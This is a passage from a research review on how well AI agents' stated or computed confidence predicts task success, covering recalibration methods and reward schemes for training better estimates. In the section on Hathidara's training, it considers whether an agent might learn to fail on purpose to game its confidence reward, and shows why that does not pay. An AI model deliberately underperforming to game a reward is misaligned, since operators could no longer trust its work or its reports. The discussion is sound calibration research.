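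*LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model's scores for training on VirtualHome. The model scores each action in recorded runs under several prompts, and a second network weights the scores so that their discounted total matches whether the run succeeded. A separate agent with 117 million parameters learns from the weighted scores. The total resembles a success forecast, but it can be computed only after the run is finished. The failed runs are also artificial, since Lee and colleagues made them by inserting random actions into 25 expert runs.

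Neither of the two VirtualHome studies compares an agent's estimate of its own success with the actual outcome, and the ALFWorld calibration studies don't cover VirtualHome. Lee and colleagues count an episode as a success when it meets every goal condition, while Wang and colleagues require a match with a recorded final state. Lee and colleagues' 250 test instructions reword the 25 training tasks, so "unseen" in their study would mean a new wording of a familiar task. An evaluator who reports calibration on VirtualHome has to specify which definition of success applies and what "unseen" means.

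### Evidence from robot arms

Two studies of simulated robot arms address questions that the household studies leave open. Their agents are instead vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output motor commands many times per task. These agents don't state their confidence in words, so researchers have to compute it from the models' internal values.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) asked whether robots that succeed more often are also better calibrated. They measured a model's confidence before the first movement, as the average probability it gave to its chosen action. They tested four models on sets of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials per set. Including compressed versions of one model, they tested 22 combinations of model and task set. The last column of the table shows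 the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate.

| Model | Task set | Success | ECE | Brier | Brier of constant |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

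For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE tended to be lower when success rates were higher. NORA and UniVLA showed no clear pattern. NORA had an ECE of 0.210 on the Object tasks, where it failed only 4% of the time. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.04 of that error, so NORA was mostly underconfident. An agent whose confidence stays near 0.75 will look well calibrated on tasks of medium difficulty but badly calibrated on easy ones.

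All four models had better Brier scores when they succeeded more often, but much of that improvement comes from the base rate. In all 22 combinations, the robot's confidence had a worse Brier score than the constant forecast. When Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence with the average for its combination, the Brier scores generally changed little.

Zollo and Zemel then tracked two versions of OpenVLA during the task. Calibration improved until about halfway through, then leveled off or got worse. Confidence also differed most between successful and failed trials around the halfway point. Near the end, confidence in the next movement may be high even though the robot has already knocked over the bottle it was meant to lift. They measured progress as a share of each trial's final length, which an operator can't know while the robot is still working.

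Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, trained a small network to measure how closely a robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations, then used the outcomes of past trials to convert the network's output into a probability. For a robot policy called π0.5, which succeeded in about 91% of trials, a constant forecast had a lower ECE than VLAConf (0.017 against 0.062). But VLAConf had a higher AUROC (0.876 against 0.5) and a better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094). With another model, OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf's Brier score improved from 0.161 before the first movement to 0.107 halfway through, while its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.119. Comparing the two moments by ECE alone would therefore favor the earlier estimates, which were less informative.

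Huang and colleagues also changed the objects, layouts, lighting and camera positions. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 78% on the standard tasks to 50% on one altered set and 34% on the other, yet VLAConf's ECE was about 0.03 on both altered sets. However, they refitted the conversion using outcomes from each altered set, so the low ECE doesn't show that the original probabilities carried over. To find out whether an agent's estimates can be trusted in a new kitchen, an evaluator would have to fit any correction on familiar kitchens only and apply it unchanged in the new one.

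## Correcting estimates and training agents to make better ones

When an agent's success estimates are wrong, an evaluator can correct them afterwards or train the agent to make better ones. Correcting them takes little work and can remove almost all of the calibration error, but it adds no information about which episodes will fail. Training could add that information, and Hathidara's ALFWorld experiments test this most directly.

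### Recalibration after the fact

Recalibration means fitting a map from stated estimates to success rates on one set of episodes, then applying it to later estimates. Isotonic regression, which Lin and colleagues used, is one way to fit the map. Another is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and replaces the estimate *q* with

$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln\frac{q}{1-q} \,+\, b)}}$$

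Changing *b* raises or lowers all the estimates, and an *a* between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme. Temperature scaling is the simpler version, with *b* fixed at zero. It leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct an agent's estimates of 0.5 on tasks where it succeeds a fifth of the time.

If an agent gives only two different estimates, the map consists of two success rates, one for each estimate. The table shows such an agent in familiar rooms, where the evaluator fits the map, and in new rooms.

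| Stated estimate | Successes, familiar rooms | Corrected estimate | Successes, new rooms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 40 of 60 | 0.67 | 40 of 80 |
| 0.6 | 10 of 40 | 0.25 | 10 of 70 |

If later episodes in familiar rooms have the same success rates, the correction reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.70.

Correcting estimates with a map that always rises doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Isotonic regression can map two different estimates to the same value, which turns a correctly or wrongly ordered pair into a tie, as it did for Lin and colleagues' Llama agent. Neither kind of map can put a wrongly ordered pair in the right order without more information, such as the step number or what the agent has found so far.

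*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) reports that, on ALFWorld, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of an agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.397 to 0.110. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.022 and the Brier score to 0.110. These scores alone don't show that the corrected estimates are informative, because always forecasting the base rate would also give a Brier score of 0.110 if that rate were about 13% or 87%.

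The map doesn't need much data. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, 50 examples were enough for a substantial improvement. In ALFWorld, that would mean 50 episodes rather than 50 steps.

### Why a correction can fail in new rooms

The agent in the table succeeds half the time in familiar rooms and a third of the time in new ones. In the new rooms, the map still changes an estimate of 0.9 to 0.67, although only half of the episodes with that estimate succeed. The corrected estimates there have an ECE of 0.14.

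In this example, the base rate is the only thing that changed: 80% of successes and 40% of failures get an estimate of 0.9 in both sets of rooms. There is a standard fix for this case. If the base rate is $b_{\text{old}}$ where the evaluator fitted the map and $b_{\text{new}}$ in the new rooms, one multiplies the odds of each corrected estimate by

$$r = \frac{b_{\text{new}}/(1-b_{\text{new}})}{b_{\text{old}}/(1-b_{\text{old}})}$$

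Here *r* is 0.5, so the odds are halved. An estimate of 0.67 has odds of 2 to 1, which become 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. The estimate of 0.25 becomes 0.14. Both estimates now match the success rates in the new rooms.

Adjusting estimates for the success rate in new rooms requires knowing that rate, and it works only if nothing else has changed. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this adjustment on a related problem. A separate predictor used the first part of a coding agent's run to forecast success or failure, and the run was stopped once the predictor's confidence reached 95%. Cao trained and Platt-scaled the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth. When the tenth was gpt-5-mini, only 78% of the runs predicted to succeed did, and the predictor's average confidence was 19 percentage points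 too high. Adjusting for gpt-5-mini's actual success rate reduced this gap only to 14 points. The adjustment worked better for forecasts of failure, pooled over all ten agents, where it reduced the gap from 11 points to 4.

It is hard to predict whether a calibration map fitted on one task will work on another. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed confidence from 48 features of an agent's finished run. They fitted this calculation on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it to the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a calculation fitted on the harder exam directly. The AUROC was about 0.645 in both cases, so the transferred calculation ranked runs about equally well even though its probabilities were much less well calibrated. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the calculation fitted on MMLU-Pro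 had a lower ECE than one fitted on StrategyQA itself (0.028 against 0.055).

Correction can also worsen calibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that this could happen to image classifiers when the test images differed severely from those used to fit the correction. The same could happen in ALFWorld, where some of Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded more often on unseen games than on seen ones. A correction that lowered such an agent's estimates to fit the seen games might lower them too far for the unseen ones.

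The safest way to correct estimates in a new setting is to collect some outcomes there. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a trained predictor of whether language models' answers are right. On subjects the predictor had never seen, Platt scaling with about 100 labeled answers reduced its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but did not restore its lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Using 100 of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games this way would leave only 34 for testing. An evaluator could instead fit the scaling on all but one of the unseen rooms, test it on the remaining room, and repeat this for each room.

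### How Hathidara trains the agent

Hathidara uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The live version runs for 120 rounds, each with five steps.

1. Pick four tasks from a pool of 45 that the untrained agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The agent attempts each task six times, stating its confidence *c* after every action.
2. Record the outcome *Y* of each attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and give every step in the attempt that label.
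3. Score each step's confidence by 1 − (*c* − *Y*)².
4. Compare each step's results with the average for the six attempts at that task.
5. Adjust the model so that text from better-than-average steps becomes more likely and text from worse-than-average steps less likely.

The score in step 3 is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p*, its expected value is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², so the agent does best by stating *p*. If the agent is instead scored by the simpler 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, the expected value is 1 − *p* + *c*(2*p* − 1). This is linear in *c*, so the agent does best by stating 0 when *p* is below one half and 1 when it is above.

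The comparison in step 4 gives each step an advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favors it:

$$A = (Y - \bar Y) + (r - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the six attempts that succeeded, *r* is the step's reward and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. The first part favors actions from successful attempts, and the second favors good confidence estimates.

Suppose all six attempts at a task fail. The first part is then zero for every step. If half the steps gave a confidence of 0.8 and half gave 0.2, their scores are 0.36 and 0.96, averaging 0.66. The advantages are −0.30 and +0.30, so the agent learns to give lower estimates for this task, including at the first step.

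Certain failure is easy to predict, so one might worry that the agent will learn to fail on purpose. If it always states its true chance *p*, its expected confidence score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is as high for certain failure as for certain success. But the advantage also includes the outcome itself. Leaving out the group averages, the expected total is

$$p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$$

which rises with *p*, so failing on purpose doesn't pay. The incentive to improve is weak on hard tasks, though. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the total, compared with 0.1 if the outcome alone counted.

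The full reward for a step has two more terms:

$$r = \bigl[1 - (c-Y)^2\bigr] + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c) + 0.2\,e$$

The middle term, a spread term, is largest at *c* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Hathidara added it to keep the estimates from collapsing to 0 or 1. The last term rewards the agent for writing its confidence in the right format, with *e* = 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

The spread term makes the reward-maximizing estimate differ from the true probability. Setting the derivative of the full reward to zero gives *c* = (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so the best estimate is 0.14 for an agent that is certain to fail and 0.86 for one that is certain to succeed. In one variant, Hathidara replaced the spread term with a dispersion term that rewards estimates for being far from the group's average, which pushes them apart instead of toward the middle. Another variant, balanced Brier, gives successes and failures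 equal total weight within each group, which also shifts the best estimate. In a group with both outcomes, the best estimate for an attempt with the group's average chance of success is 0.5, even if that average is 0.2.

### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first tried an offline version that needed less compute. It splits one recorded run per game into steps and prompts the model for an action and a confidence at each step. The model is rewarded for repeating the recorded action, for using the right format and for confidence that matches the recorded outcome. This is a looser test of foresight, because the model's confidence is scored against the recorded outcome even when it proposes a different action.

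After training, the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence on held-out ALFWorld recordings rose from 0.517 to 0.681. The most confident tenth of steps succeeded 4.33 times as often as average, up from 1.55 times. Some of the improvement came from the agent stating a confidence number more reliably, since the untrained agent already had an AUROC of 0.610 on the steps where it stated one.

Two simpler predictors did better than the trained confidence. A formula using only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.787, and the untrained model's mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.741.

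Hathidara removed the part of the agent's confidence that step number and output length could explain, to see whether the rest held any information. The AUROC of the rest was 0.626 after training, up from 0.534, so the agent had learned something beyond how far along the run was. But the untrained model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.707 after the same adjustment. An operator who can read the model's token probabilities would therefore have ranked these ALFWorld steps better by using entropy, without any training.

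The offline gain was larger on WebShop, where AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.850 and the formula reached only 0.799. These figures come from about 20 successful steps. In a separate WebShop comparison, six different scores for confidence, including the simpler one that rewards answers of 0 or 1, all gave an AUROC between 0.820 and 0.882. The choice of score could still matter, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates and not on whether they are too extreme.

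A control without a confidence score reached only 0.559. However, it wrote a readable number just 56% of the time, and the software filled in 0.5 for the rest. By the earlier formula for missing answers, even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.66, so formatting caused part of the control's disadvantage.

### Training the live agent

In the live version, the agent learns from its own attempts. Hathidara trained four versions of the 7B agent, each with a different confidence reward, plus a control rewarded only for task success and correct format. The table shows their results on 128 held-out ALFWorld tasks. "Early" means the first three steps. The constant forecast for each version is always that version's success rate.

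| Version | Task success | ECE, all steps | ECE, early | Brier, early | Brier of constant, early | AUROC, early |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.229 | 0.161 | 0.689 |
| Format-only control | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.290 | 0.229 | 0.153 | 0.708 |
| Brier, spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.761 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.765 |
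| Brier, dispersion | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.790 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.737 |

The confidence rewards greatly reduced ECE and left task success about the same. The reduction in ECE is the least impressive result, because an agent could reduce it to zero by always stating the base rate. Hathidara also makes this point, noting that the average estimate over all steps fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while about 5% of steps belong to a successful episode.

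By the Brier score over all steps, too, the trained agents' estimates were about as good as a constant forecast at the base rate. The score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The base rate over all steps was between 0.046 and 0.057, depending on the version, and constant forecasts at those rates also score between 0.044 and 0.054.

In the early steps, all four trained versions had better Brier scores than their constant forecasts, by margins of 3% to about 12%. The untrained agent's score was 43% worse than its constant forecast's.

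The versions with the dispersion term looked best calibrated over all steps but were the worst calibrated early on, when their average estimate was about 0.10, roughly half the actual success rate. With the spread term, the average early estimate was 0.18 to 0.19, close to the success rate. Over all steps, the average estimate with the spread term stayed near 0.16, although success was much rarer. The spread versions are therefore better calibrated for an operator who wants to decide in the first few steps whether to take over, despite their higher overall ECE.

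Platt scaling could have removed most of the untrained agent's calibration error without any training, so AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank successes above failures, is the better test of what training added. AUROC on early steps rose by 0.048 to 0.101. The 95% interval for each increase excludes zero, though only barely for the smallest. The control's increase of 0.019 could be due to chance. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, a statistically significant increase for three of the four versions.

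### What the live agent learned

The ranking improves mostly because the trained agents better predict which tasks will fail. At the first step, before any reply from the game, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agents had learned to identify hard tasks from the goal and the room, though their first-step estimates still did not distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed ones. Training can have this effect because, when all six attempts at a task fail, the update lowers the agent's estimates for that task from the first step onward.

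The untrained agent already had much of this knowledge, but it appeared only when the agent's estimates were averaged over several attempts at a task. If an operator lets the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, the success rate is 36% for the untrained agent and 35% to 36% for the trained ones. Training therefore didn't help choose between tasks when six attempts at each were available, but it made individual estimates more informative, which helps an operator who sees only one attempt.

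Before the experiment, Hathidara chose a harder main measure, which tests whether early confidence separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. The untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.606 on this measure, and the four trained versions ranged from 0.585 to 0.661. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, all four scored slightly lower than the untrained agent, and none met the criterion set in advance. These comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so they can't rule out a modest improvement or decline.

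Hathidara ran each online version with a single training seed, so the differences between rewards may partly reflect chance in training. The intervals account for variation in the choice of test tasks but not between training runs. One run took about eight hours on a single H200 GPU, so repeating each version several times would be feasible. The training and test games have different random seeds, but the test games may still take place in rooms used in training.

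A 14B agent trained with the Brier and spread reward also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.016 to +0.073). Only six or seven of its test tasks had both successes and failures, too few to judge whether its estimates could distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

### TextWorld and WebShop

On TextWorld, training raised the live agent's task success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%, and the agent's confidence seemed to better distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. On tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, and both intervals exclude zero. The AUROC gain had disappeared by the end of the episode.

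Over the first three steps, AUROC was 0.476 for the untrained agent, 0.506 for the agent trained with the confidence reward and 0.517 for the format-only control, each measured on the agent's own mixed tasks. Hathidara compared the agents at a point when they wrote readable numbers about equally often, but could not tell whether the gain came from the confidence reward or from better formatting. Pooled over all steps, AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.702, a difference that could be due to chance.

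The live WebShop test was inconclusive. The untrained agent succeeded in 0.9% of episodes and the trained one in 1.6%, so there were almost no successes to predict.

### Prospective Hindsight

*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the model learn more from attempts where the agent's prediction was wrong, but doesn't reward the prediction itself.

After the agent acts but before it gets any feedback, the software prompts the same model to predict whether the action will succeed. The possible answers are success, failure and unsure. Comparing the prediction with the outcome puts each attempt into one of four cells.

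| Prediction | Outcome | Cell | Weight when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Success | Success | Confident success | 1 |
| Success | Failure | Overconfident failure | 2 |
| Failure | Success | Underconfident success | 2 |
| Failure | Failure | Aware failure | 1 |

The method multiplies the training loss for each attempt by 1 + αξ, where ξ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right or "unsure". It doesn't change the reward. For conversations, it averages three predictions and sets ξ to half the distance between that average and the outcome, so a partly wrong prediction increases the weight less than a completely wrong one.

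No part of the loss directly trains the prediction. Zhang and colleagues expect the prediction to improve because the same model acts and predicts, so training its actions also changes its predictions.

They tested the method on chemistry questions, tool-use tasks and a math-tutoring assistant, but not on ALFWorld or VirtualHome. The next table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on the chemistry questions and tool-use tasks. The overconfident-failure rate is the share of predicted successes that fail, measured at the end of training. The controls give the same extra weight to randomly chosen attempts or to every failure.

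| Attempts given extra weight (α = 1) | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry overconfident failures | Tool-use accuracy | Tool-use overconfident failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions | 64.0% | 23.9% | 58.2% | 33.6% |

Giving extra weight to wrong predictions produced the lowest overconfident-failure rate on both chemistry and tool use, without lowering accuracy. But on chemistry, giving extra weight to every failure, which requires no predictions, did almost as well. On tool use, random weighting achieved more than half of the reduction.

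The strength of the weighting also had less effect than one would expect. On chemistry, α = 0.5 gave the lowest rate, 20.9%, but α = 0.1 already reduced it from 34.2% to 25.3%. The average weight with α = 0.1 was never far above 1, so some of the benefit may be variation between training runs.

The overconfident-failure rate also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a model always predicts success, the rate equals its failure rate. Early in the chemistry training with α = 1, the model succeeded on 26.0% of attempts, and 73.2% of its predicted successes failed, close to the 74.0% it would have had by always predicting success. By the end, it succeeded on 67.5% of attempts, and 23.9% of its predicted successes failed, compared with 32.5% if it had always predicted success. The predictions had become informative, but most of the fall from 73.2% came from the model getting more answers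 right.

The tutoring assistant erred in the opposite direction, usually by predicting failure for a response that then succeeded. With α = 1, the method reduced wrong predictions under all three training methods tested. The rate fell from 16.5% to 12.2% with GRPO, and from 37.2% to 18.1% when the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen the user's reply. These outcomes are less certain than ALFWorld's because a judge built on the same base model decided whether each response had succeeded.

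With GRPO and α = 2, the overconfident-failure rate fell to 2.5%, the lowest for GRPO, but only because the model had begun to predict failure almost every time. It was wrong in 16.0% of its predictions, nearly as often as without the method.

Prospective Hindsight would also count an agent in ALFWorld as underconfident even if it knew its chance of success exactly. If that chance is 0.3 and the agent must predict either success or failure, it should predict failure, and it will be wrong in three attempts out of ten. The method would count all three as underconfident successes and double their weight. Under Hathidara's score, the agent can answer 0.3, which gives a higher average score than any other number.
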